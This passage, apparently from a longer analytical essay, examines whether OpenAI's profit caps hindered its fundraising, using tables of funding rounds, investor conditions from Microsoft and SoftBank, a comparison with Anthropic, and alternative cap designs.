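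Holders did get chances to sell when OpenAI arranged them, such as Thrive's planned purchase. Private companies with ordinary shares often restrict sales too, so the need for consent is only a minor drawback compared with owning a share in another private company. A bigger drawback is that the buyer inherits a partly used cap.

A stock market listing would have been harder still. The Aestas agreement ruled out any sale through an established securities market and any sale that would push the number of registered holders above 2,000. Much of this was for tax reasons, since Aestas was set up to be taxed as a partnership and American law taxes most partnerships as corporations once their interests trade publicly. OpenAI could have dealt with that by turning the for-profit into a corporation, which can still limit what its shares pay.

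A limited payout does not by itself prevent trading either, since investors trade bonds every day and bonds pay a fixed maximum. But bonds also come with payment dates and a legal right to the money. Aestas members had a similar limit on their gains but none of a lender's protection if the money did not come. The first page of their agreement warns that the company "may never make a profit" and that it may put all its cash back into research.

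That made being able to sell especially important. OpenAI was losing $14 billion a year in 2026, according to The Next Web, so nobody could count on being paid out of profits soon. A listing was the obvious way for large investors to get their money back. Exchanges trade identical units, but OpenAI's interests had different multiples, had used up different amounts of their caps and stood at different places in the queue. Each kind would have needed its own price, and the price of those closest to their caps would have stopped rising as the company grew.

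## Comparing the money raised with and without caps

OpenAI raised more than $13 billion from investors under caps before any plan to remove the caps became public. Since the conversion, it has announced about ten times as much in uncapped investment. Critics cite the first figure and OpenAI can cite the second, but readers can't infer much about the effect of the caps from either without some explanation.

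### The funding record

| Date | Amount | Source of the money | Valuation of the company | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | $137 million | Donors | None | Gifts |
| 2019 | Over $100 million | First-round investors | About $1 billion | Cap of 100 times |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Not public | Cap of 20 times |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | Microsoft | Not public | Cap of 6 times |
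| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft | Not public | Cap of 6 times, with the escalator |
| April 2023 | $300 million | Venture capital firms | $29 billion | Capped |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital and others | $157 billion | Conditional on the conversion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | SoftBank and others | $300 billion | Conditional on the conversion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $852 billion | Uncapped |
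| November 2026 | $11 billion | Not disclosed | $1.25 trillion | Uncapped, round still open |

The first row is OpenAI's count of the cash gifts it received, and Not for Private Gain gives a slightly lower total of $130.5 million. The April 2023 entry comes from InforCapital's list of funding rounds.

Investors in the October 2024 and March 2025 rounds already expected OpenAI to remove its profit caps, and even the critics' letter cites reports that recent investments depended on their removal. Excluding those two rounds, OpenAI raised about $13.4 billion under caps, 97% of it from Microsoft.

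### The critics' inference

Critics conclude from the Microsoft deals that caps do not stop large investments, because OpenAI raised $10 billion in one deal with returns capped at six times the investment. By early 2023 OpenAI had raised more than the $10 billion its leaders had once thought AGI would require, and nearly a hundred times what its donors had given in cash.

The caps do not seem to have caused the trouble OpenAI had raising money in those years. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. But according to its later account, by 2020 it could raise more capital only if it showed that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. In that account, OpenAI mentions no investor who objected to the caps at that stage.

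The money OpenAI raised under the cap is good evidence that investors will put billions into a capped company. But that evidence comes almost entirely from one investor, Microsoft, which was buying more than a capped share of the profits.

### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing before it invested in the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that Microsoft initially offered the computing cheaply as a loss leader, hoping for a marketing benefit. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, Azure, its cloud business, became the preferred platform for OpenAI's research. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that some of the money might therefore return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI and gained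 the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that by the end of the three deals, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to build products on OpenAI's technology (though OpenAI could still sell its own products), access to OpenAI's know-how, and a part in "major decisions" that affected how the technology reached the market. It could also place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI.

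The caps limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor, but not what it charged OpenAI for computing or earned from products built on OpenAI's models. In recorded testimony that Quartz described, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $13 billion it invested. That figure is before costs, and Microsoft's computing costs were large.

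Microsoft was also entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue, and in April 2026 the two companies agreed to limit the total to $38 billion. The limit could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. If the two figures cover the same payments, Microsoft might otherwise have collected about $135 billion, well above the original $92 billion cap on its investment returns. Microsoft could not have counted on that much in January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, but it knew that if OpenAI succeeded, it would also earn money that the caps did not limit.

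Nadella's testimony is fairly direct on this point. He said that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

Nadella also stressed the risk, calling the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. It was also relying on another company for technology that it might have developed itself. Nadella had a reason to emphasise all this, since Microsoft was a defendant and Musk's lawyers were trying to show how much it had gained. But if he was right about the danger, the critics' inference is weaker. A cap of six times the money invested is low for an investment that could easily return nothing, so the other benefits must have mattered more to Microsoft.

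The invented investor from the discussion of caps needs an average of 4.05 times the money after ten years, but could expect at most 3 times under a cap of six times. The shortfall is $1.05 for every dollar invested, which is worth about 26 cents today at the required 15% a year (1.05 ÷ 4.05). A $10 billion investment on these terms would therefore make sense only if it brought other benefits worth about $2.6 billion today, though the escalator would reduce this figure. An exclusive licence and a huge cloud customer could well be worth that much to Microsoft, but not to a pension fund.

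### Why there were no other backers

Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had supported a young lab that no one else was willing to fund. Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation and others had in fact already invested, but none of them put in anything close to a billion dollars.

The caps seem unlikely to have kept other investors away in 2019, though OpenAI could argue that they did. The caps were still high, and OpenAI had around 100 employees, no product, and no definite plan for making money. Most funds would have had enough reason to decline even without a cap.

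The argument is more plausible for 2023, when Microsoft's returns were capped at six times its investment. But by then Microsoft's rights were another obstacle. OpenAI could grant an exclusive licence only once, so it could not have offered Google or Amazon what it had given Microsoft. A fund that invested after Microsoft would also have owned part of a company that had promised Microsoft some of its revenue. Business Chief expected the 2026 limit on those payments to make OpenAI more appealing to investors. OpenAI had persuaded Microsoft to accept a low cap partly by granting it rights that made the company worth less to the next investor, and it could not have kept doing that for long.

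### Would a financial investor have accepted the same cap?

The closest thing to a test of whether investors would accept caps came in April 2023, when five venture firms (Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global and Khosla) invested $300 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion. Venture firms have no cloud service to sell and make their money from the value of their stakes, yet these five were evidently willing to hold capped interests. Thrive's later plan to buy from existing holders at a valuation of $86 billion is further evidence that such investors existed, although that purchase would bring OpenAI no new money.

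This gives the critics only limited support, because InforCapital does not list the caps that the five firms accepted. If OpenAI capped their returns at 20 or 30 times their investment, their decision to invest doesn't show how funds would have reacted to Microsoft's cap of six times. The firms also invested only 3% of what Microsoft had put in three months earlier. That small sum doesn't prove that funds disliked the caps, because OpenAI may not have wanted more from them after being promised $10 billion.

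### Who bought the uncapped shares

Most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026 came from companies that had other business with it, although removing the caps might have been expected to draw much more from ordinary funds. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, while SoftBank and Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI mainly uses, put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI announced a strategic partnership with Amazon and a computing deal with Nvidia on the same day as the three investments, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

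The three companies supplied 90% of the round. The remaining $12 billion came from Microsoft, from individuals who invested more than $3 billion through their banks, and from many funds, including BlackRock, Fidelity and Temasek.

That $12 billion is forty times the $300 million that venture firms invested in April 2023. But the $12 billion was about 1.4% of OpenAI's valuation at the time, even with Microsoft's part included, and the $300 million was about 1%. (If SoftBank counts as a financial investor, the 2026 figure rises to about 5%, but SoftBank also works with OpenAI on data centres.) So financial investors put more money into OpenAI mainly because the company had become so much more valuable.

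However, OpenAI has to pay for its chips in dollars, and the percentages may hide some of the effect of the caps. A cap lowers the price investors will pay for the company, so the $29 billion valuation might have been higher without one.

### The round that OpenAI could not fill

The next round was much harder to sell. In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the fundraising target to about $20 billion, as Dina reported. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to invest the most, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region.

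Investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on November 6. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that up to $9 billion more might follow. By the start of December, OpenAI had extended the deadline because it was having trouble raising the rest. It was still struggling to reach $20 billion on December 4, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

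Investors gave the Financial Times several reasons, which *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarises. They found the company's finances opaque and worried about how fast it was spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Investors were also concerned about the price. Two thought OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Neither account mentions an investor who objected to the nonprofit's control or to the company's structure.

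OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that 1.2 billion people used its services every week. But Forlini reported that annualised revenue had then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below what the company had expected. She also cites a source who put OpenAI's balance sheet at $130 billion. If all of that is available to spend, it would last nearly three years at the $45 billion a year that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. However, OpenAI had also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a report that Deutscher cites.

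The episode gives OpenAI's case some indirect support. OpenAI responded to doubtful investors by lowering its share price, as a company with ordinary shares can. With a low cap, it would have had to cut the price much further to persuade the same investors, as the example of the hypothetical investor showed. Caps that caused little trouble while investors were enthusiastic could have made raising money very expensive in the autumn of 2026.

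### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never capped its investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation, and its founders set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that has the power to choose a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. In November 2026 it raised about $81 billion by listing on the stock market, four times what OpenAI was trying to raise at the time. By December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price, even though AI stocks in general had fallen.

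OpenAI had argued that investors who disliked its caps could buy ordinary shares in a rival instead. Events in 2026 partly support this, because investors were comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and moving money between them. Dina reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its funding round before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, because the two companies draw on similar investors. An investor in both told the Financial Times that the "biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

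But OpenAI also needs to show that a cap would have affected investors' choice. The 2026 rounds offer no evidence of that, since both companies were selling uncapped shares. The businesses were different enough to explain the preference. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1,127% higher than a year before, according to Deutscher, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by 77%. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was about $567 million, and OpenAI's was roughly 24 times as large.

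Anthropic is more useful as evidence about control than about caps. Its investors put up a record sum for a company whose shareholders do not choose most of the board, so it is hard to believe that investors at this scale refuse every unusual structure. They might still have refused a cap, because investors who don't mind who appoints the directors may care a great deal about the size of the possible profit. A listing also reaches people who would never join a private round, because they can sell their shares the next day. A company of similar size and growth that kept its caps would be a better comparison, but none exists.

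### What else changed

OpenAI itself had changed almost beyond recognition between Microsoft's last capped investment and the uncapped round of 2026. Its revenue was about $300 million a month in August 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, and $2 billion a month by March 2026, according to OpenAI. Here is how the company's valuation compares with twelve times its monthly revenue:

| Funding round | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
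|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $3.6 billion | $157 billion | 44 |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | $852 billion | 36 |
| November 2026 | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion | 25 |

Between October 2024 and March 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose a little more than fivefold, while its revenue rose nearly sevenfold. Revenue growth alone could therefore explain the whole increase in valuation. Removing the caps may still have had an effect. Investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger and its growth slows, so the ratio of valuation to revenue might have fallen further with the caps in place. Investors in October 2024 were also already expecting a conversion, so the price they paid probably included some of the benefit.

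Investors' enthusiasm for AI also changed. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 but could not fill a $20 billion round by early December, though it was selling the same kind of share. Some investors may have had as much OpenAI stock as they wanted after the March round, and the price was 47% higher in the later round. Still, if the amount investors will provide can change this much in nine months with no change in the shares' terms, a difference between 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of the caps.

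OpenAI also had not tried to raise such sums before. Amazon's commitment alone was almost four times as large as everything OpenAI had raised under caps when no conversion was expected. Microsoft's $10 billion investment shows that one company with a special interest in the technology would accept a low cap at that size. It doesn't show whether a group of investors would have provided $40 billion or $100 billion on similar terms, since OpenAI never completed a round of that size with caps that investors expected to keep. The rounds of October 2024 and March 2025 provide better evidence, because investors negotiated over what would happen to their money if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

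## Reading the conditions investors attached

The terms of the October 2024 and March 2025 rounds are the strongest direct evidence for OpenAI's case, because they record what investors demanded when committing billions of dollars.

| | October 2024 round | March 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| Change required | A new corporate structure without the profit cap | A "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" |
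| Deadline | October 2026 | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances |
| If OpenAI missed it | Investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the price | SoftBank's second payment would fall from as much as $30 billion to $10 billion |
| Did the condition cover the caps? | Yes, according to press reports | Yes, as part of the waterfall |
| Did it cover nonprofit control? | Reports differ | SoftBank did not mention it |

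### The October 2024 terms

The $6.6 billion came in as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares once agreed conditions are met. During the talks, *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (Hu and Cai, Reuters) reported that the valuation depended on OpenAI removing the profit cap. If OpenAI could not do so, it would have to renegotiate the valuation at which the notes converted, probably to a lower figure.

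The final terms were tougher. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed the changes in two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). A Reuters report in ThePrint said they could either do that or renegotiate the valuation. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the notes would normally convert into a little over 4% of the company, but investors could try to negotiate a larger stake if OpenAI missed the deadline. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* adds that OpenAI would owe 9% interest on any refund. If that is a yearly rate, refunding the full $6.6 billion in October 2026 would have required about $7.8 billion.

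It is less clear whether the condition covered nonprofit control. Hu and Cai named the cap, Axios wrote of a shift to a for-profit structure, and Transformer wrote that OpenAI had promised to become a public benefit corporation. Days before the round closed, Cyprus Mail (2024) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and was also trying to remove the cap. Investors who signed in October therefore had reason to expect both changes but may not have made both a condition. In May 2025, according to The Information, OpenAI argued that becoming a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock would satisfy its commitment to investors such as Thrive and SoftBank. If so, the commitment did not require ending nonprofit control.

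### The SoftBank terms

SoftBank set out its conditions in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). A company's "economic waterfall" is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much. OpenAI's waterfall included the caps, the order of claims and the nonprofit's residual profits, but not the right to appoint directors.

The wording of SoftBank's condition supports OpenAI's case for changing the terms of existing investments as well as new ones. SoftBank asked for a change to the waterfall of the whole for-profit, and OpenAI could hardly have met that condition by giving SoftBank uncapped shares and leaving every earlier claim in place. But SoftBank did not ask for everyone to hold identical claims. Its own stake was to become preferred shares, which would let it recover its investment before common shareholders received anything if the company closed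 or was sold. Those shares would convert to common stock when OpenAI went public.

SoftBank may have had other conditions too. Its annual report, *Toward the ASI Era* (2025), refers to "certain closing conditions including the recapitalization". Reuters described the terms even more loosely, writing that the round depended on a transition to "for-profit status", which could refer to the caps, control or both.

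Accounts also differ on how much money was at stake. SoftBank had agreed to provide up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors. It would pay $10 billion in April 2025 regardless. If OpenAI then missed the deadline, SoftBank would owe only another $10 billion, halving its total commitment to $20 billion. CNBC added the other investors' $10 billion to that figure and reported that the round would shrink only to $30 billion. OpenAI stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion, depending on whether the other investors still paid.

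PYMNTS reports that roughly $19 billion in total funding depended on the restructuring. That would fit the $6.6 billion from 2024 plus $12.5 billion from SoftBank, whose share of the second payment would have fallen from $22.5 billion to $10 billion without the restructuring. However, PYMNTS gives the end of 2025 as the deadline for the whole sum, while Axios reported a two-year deadline for the 2024 round. A second PYMNTS article says some of the money might have turned from equity into debt, which OpenAI could have kept using for a while but would eventually have had to repay.

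### The investors who declined

OpenAI also said that its structure had driven investors away. On May 15, 2025, its lawyers sent California's attorney general a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), answering a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. They wrote that "many potential investors" in the recent rounds had declined, and that the investments OpenAI did secure depended on "near-term structure changes".

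The lawyers blamed this on a structure that did not offer investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", not on nonprofit control. OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that the nonprofit would stay in control, so blaming control would have undermined its own plan.

The letter deserves some weight, since OpenAI had good reason not to mislead an official who could go to court to stop the restructuring. But the lawyers did not name any of the investors or say how many there were or how much they might have invested. They also did not distinguish investors who disliked the caps from those who found the contracts confusing, and those problems have different remedies.

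Hu and Cai reported in September 2024 that Apple planned to invest in OpenAI, but Axios confirmed in October that it had not. Apple may have objected to the structure, the price or something else. OpenAI still raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, slightly more than the $6.5 billion at $150 billion it had been seeking. Hu and Cai also described strong demand from investors.

None of this contradicts the letter, because a round can attract more money than the company wants even if many investors turn it down. Also, the strong demand was for notes that came with a promise of restructuring.

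### What investors asked for and what they would have accepted

The conditions show what investors asked for, which may be more than they needed. OpenAI was already considering a restructuring when they negotiated the October 2024 terms. Its lawyers told California in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganisation "for the past year", so the discussion began some months before the round. An investor who hears that a company intends to remove a limit on its profits loses nothing by writing the removal into the contract. The same investor might have accepted a higher cap or a lower price if OpenAI had said the caps were staying.

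Under the October 2024 terms, if the restructuring did not happen, investors could take a larger share of the company instead of a refund. Anyone who chose that option would have accepted the caps at a lower valuation. If the two sides had halved the valuation, for example, the investors' stake would have doubled from about 4.2% to 8.4%. This would have diluted the other holders, but OpenAI would have kept the $6.6 billion.

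SoftBank went further by committing to provide $20 billion even if OpenAI did not recapitalise. That is more than OpenAI had raised from all its investors before anyone expected it to remove the profit caps. In the interpreted transcript of *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025), SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, was asked what a cut to $20 billion would mean for joint projects. He answered that the sum was "still big enough" and that the relationship would not change.

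This counts against the strictest version of OpenAI's claim but doesn't refute it. SoftBank made its commitment when it expected the restructuring to succeed, and an investor can accept a bad outcome that it considers unlikely. If SoftBank had known in March 2025 that the caps would stay, it might have offered much less than $20 billion. Like Microsoft, it also had other business with OpenAI, including the Stargate data centre project and a joint venture in Japan. And even on the most favourable reading, the condition halved SoftBank's commitment, and some of that reduction may well have come from the caps.

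### Would anyone have asked for a refund?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doubted that the threat of refunds was serious by the time of the conversion. The investors entitled to refunds had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion. It was now worth $500 billion, so he could not see why they would want their money back.

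The arithmetic supports him. A $100 million investment at a $157 billion valuation would have been worth about $318 million at $500 billion, ignoring dilution from later rounds. The refund, with two years' interest at 9%, would have been about $119 million, which would have been better only if OpenAI had been worth less than roughly $186 billion.

However, the people who valued OpenAI at $500 billion expected the conversion to succeed. A failure would have lowered the price, and a refund would have become attractive if the price had dropped by more than about 63%. A fall that steep was possible if the caps were low. For the hypothetical investor, a cap of ten times the investment reduced the highest acceptable valuation by about three-quarters. The October 2024 investors could also have threatened to take a refund to win a larger stake, even if they didn't want the cash.

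The earlier investors would have had to choose to withdraw money that OpenAI already had, whereas the amount SoftBank still owed would have shrunk automatically if OpenAI missed the deadline. OpenAI would then have had to find up to $20 billion elsewhere, soon after failing to complete a restructuring it had promised investors.

But the rise in OpenAI's valuation weakens this threat too. SoftBank had agreed to buy at $300 billion, so a $22.5 billion payment would buy a stake worth $37.5 billion at the later valuation. That gave it a strong reason to pay even without an obligation. OpenAI could also have offered any shares SoftBank didn't buy to other investors at a higher price. Raising $20 billion would have meant selling 6.7% of the company at a $300 billion valuation, but only 5% at $400 billion. The missed deadline would have been a serious problem only if the failed restructuring had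 also destroyed most of the rise in OpenAI's value, or if OpenAI had needed the cash before it could find other buyers.

### A deadline OpenAI had agreed to

In 2025 OpenAI cited the conditions as evidence that it had to restructure. But its own leaders had accepted those conditions, and in doing so had promised investors the change. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit that signed the conditions, and Hu and Cai noted that removing the cap would need the board's approval.

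The second deadline made the problem worse. The October 2024 terms gave OpenAI two years, but in March 2025, with Musk's lawsuit under way and Delaware's attorney general already reviewing the plan, it accepted new terms that left about nine months. It also needed Microsoft's agreement, which it still lacked in May, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). A short deadline gives more bargaining power to anyone whose consent a company needs, because delay hurts the company more.

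By the summer of 2025, OpenAI urgently needed to restructure, in the sense that it would lose funding if it didn't. It had partly created that urgency itself. Critics object that a charity should not be able to justify giving up an asset by first promising to give it up.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that if investors would not have signed without the promise, the conditions only put existing pressure in writing, and refusing them would have meant going without the money. Companies often accept deadlines because the alternative is a worse deal or no deal.

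Which side is right depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the investors' conditions. It would help to know whether OpenAI ever offered the same notes with permanent caps at a lower valuation, and how investors responded. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned no such offer in their letter to California, though it would have strengthened their case considerably. OpenAI may still have made one, but without that evidence, the company is relying on the terms of contracts it chose to sign.

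### What happened when OpenAI kept nonprofit control

OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 was the closest thing to an experiment. Weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported OpenAI's argument that it needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. The new plan kept that control but removed the caps, so investors had to decide whether removing the caps alone was enough.

Altman called the new plan "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control*, and said that SoftBank's money would still come. But Fortune (2025) warned that OpenAI needed many more investors, who "may not be so accommodating".

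SoftBank raised no objection. Goto told reporters the following week that he did not think the new direction was bad and that SoftBank had expected it. With Musk's lawsuit in mind, another investor told The Information that the plan was the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". That investor may have preferred an end to nonprofit control, but was satisfied with a plan that kept it.

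Investors' later decisions are better evidence than these remarks. In August, investors offered more money for part of the round than OpenAI could accept. The investment firm Dragoneer put in $2.8 billion, and T. Rowe Price, TPG and Blackstone invested for the first time, Fortune (2025) reported. On December 26, SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion. Other investors had contributed $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, which brought the round to $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

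OpenAI raised slightly more than it had planned after deciding to keep nonprofit control. This is strong evidence against the December 2024 case for ending that control, because if control had been keeping investors away, some of the money should have fallen through. Transformer had inferred from the refund terms that investors placed a high value on removing the charity's control. The inference was reasonable in 2024, but investors later put in tens of billions of dollars without getting that change.

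SoftBank had little reason to walk away over control, because it had already committed to invest and by December was buying at a price far below OpenAI's valuation at the time. The new investors in August had made no such commitment, so they are the better test of whether investors would accept the structure. But OpenAI's annual recurring revenue had risen from $10 billion in June to more than $13 billion, and this rapid growth may have made them willing to overlook a structure they disliked.

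Investors may also have thought that the nonprofit's control would make little practical difference. Axios judged that the nonprofit's board was by then "much more tightly" under Altman's control than the one that had dismissed him in 2023. Investors comfortable with this board might still have refused to invest under a more independent one. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer in 2024 that ending the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. He could still be right, since investors can accept an arrangement and pay less because of it. But the events of 2025 rule out the stronger claim that OpenAI could not raise the money at all with the nonprofit in charge.

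They are much weaker evidence about the caps, because OpenAI removed the caps under both plans. To test the caps in the same way, OpenAI would have had to announce that it was keeping them, and then see whether SoftBank cut its second payment and whether firms such as Blackstone still invested.

OpenAI gave way on control but kept its plan to remove the profit caps, possibly just because no one with the power to block that part of the plan had publicly objected to it. OpenAI reversed its position on control after talks with the attorneys general. Jennings's public statement on the revised plan discussed the charitable purpose and whether the nonprofit would keep "appropriate control", but didn't mention the caps. OpenAI's different handling of the two issues therefore doesn't show that investors refused to move on the caps.

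Still, there is better evidence that investors cared about the caps than that they cared about control. SoftBank's funding conditions covered the waterfall, which included the caps, and Hu and Cai's sources said the 2024 valuation depended on removing the cap. In May 2025, SoftBank accepted the nonprofit's control under a plan that still removed the limit on profits, as an investor who mainly wanted a larger possible payout would have done.

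## Testing whether higher or narrower caps would have sufficed

Microsoft accepted caps of about six times its investment in 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI later removed caps entirely. OpenAI had at least three ways to offer new investors far better terms than Microsoft's and still leave the nonprofit with a large claim on extreme profits.

| Arrangement | Who would have had to agree | What new investors would have gained | What the nonprofit would have kept |
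|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or rising caps for new investors | The nonprofit's board, the new investors and possibly Microsoft | A limit too high to matter in most outcomes | Residual profits, after a larger set of claims |
| Ordinary shares for new investors, with old caps unchanged | The nonprofit's board, the new investors and probably Microsoft | Unlimited returns, alongside older claims on other terms | Residual profits on everything the new investors did not own |
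| Ordinary shares for everyone, with a large warrant for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, the new investors, Microsoft and perhaps other existing holders | Unlimited returns, but a smaller stake if the company became enormously valuable | A fixed stake that grew in extreme outcomes |

### Raising the caps for new investors

A cap that starts at ten times the investment and grows by 20% a year, like Microsoft's, reaches about 62 times the investment after ten years. The hypothetical investor considering buying in at a $300 billion valuation hoped to make at most fifty times the investment, so this cap would not reduce that return. If the best outcome came after only five years, the cap would be about 25 times and would halve the investor's return, but the investor would still have earned about 90% a year.

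Here is how the same investor would react to other rising caps. The last column assumes that OpenAI raises $30 billion at the highest valuation the investor would accept and ends up worth $15 trillion.

| Cap | Cap after ten years | Highest acceptable valuation | Investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, fixed | 10 times | $88 billion | $0.3 trillion |
| 10 times, rising 10% a year | 26 times | $229 billion | $0.8 trillion |
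| 6 times, rising 20% a year | 37 times | $287 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 10 times, rising 20% a year | 62 times | $341 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| None | No limit | $341 billion | $1.3 trillion |

This investor would not buy a share with a fixed cap of six times at any price, but would pay almost as much for one with the escalator as for an ordinary share. So OpenAI could have kept the cap and still avoided most of the damage to its valuation.

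That would have come at the nonprofit's expense, since with a cap of 62 times it gets nothing extra from these investors in any of the four outcomes. The cap would limit returns for someone who bought at $300 billion only once the company was worth about $18.6 trillion. After twenty years, that threshold would be about $115 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

Still, a limit that high costs very little to keep. Investors who see no chance of OpenAI becoming a $20 trillion company won't pay for a share of that outcome. OpenAI's founders created the caps because they took such outcomes seriously. If a charity thinks extreme profits are more likely than its investors do, it can keep a claim on those profits and barely lower the price of the shares it sells.

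Some people have proposed caps of 10,000 times the investment or more, because the best past investments have returned between 1,000 and 10,000 times. A cap in the thousands makes sense for money invested at the start. A first-round investor, who bought in at a valuation of about $1 billion, would reach a 1,000-times cap when the company was worth $1 trillion (ignoring dilution). An investor who bought in at $300 billion would reach it only at $300 trillion, so the cap would have no practical effect.

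A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that raising "$40 billion under a capped profit structure is not achievable", as quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft to unlock new funding and future IPO* (2025). The source was unnamed, had an interest in the matter and did not say how high a cap they had in mind. The claim is plausible for a fixed cap of six times, but investors would need some reason other than the size of the payout to reject a cap that reaches 62 times.

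Raising the cap may not have been enough. OpenAI told California that many investors had declined because they found the contracts confusing, and a higher cap would not have made the contracts clearer. It also would not have changed the order of payment or simplified the corporate structure. Fortune (2024) wrote that the company Microsoft had invested in sat below a holding company, another for-profit and, at the top, the nonprofit.

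### Leaving the old caps in place

Mowshowitz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that OpenAI could not raise new money if returns on it were capped. But he objects to OpenAI releasing past investors, "in exchange for nothing", from limits they had agreed to. Those investors had already paid, so he thinks the need for funds cannot explain their release. He allows that OpenAI may have got itself into a "stranglehold" of some other kind, but says that would be a different explanation from the need to raise money.

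The history supports his argument. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had told its early backers, including Microsoft, to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and people who invest on those terms have no obvious claim to better ones later.

As a rough example, suppose new investors had bought 10% of the for-profit in ordinary shares, and the other 90% of payouts had been divided under the old contracts. If the company eventually paid out $3 trillion, the old claims of $275 billion would have left the nonprofit about $2.4 trillion. If every old claim had first grown by 20% a year for ten years, the claims would have totaled $1.7 trillion and left the nonprofit about $1 trillion. With a 26% stake diluted by the same sale of shares, it would have received about $700 billion.

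The old terms were not always better, though. At a total payout of $1 trillion, the fully grown claims would have taken nearly all of it, while the diluted stake would have been worth $234 billion.

### Microsoft's consent

Microsoft is the most obvious candidate for an investor that could block the restructuring. In May 2025 it was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors, according to The Star's *Microsoft seen as key to OpenAI restructuring plan* (2025). Fortune (2025) called the nearly year-long talks with Microsoft the main obstacle to the restructuring.

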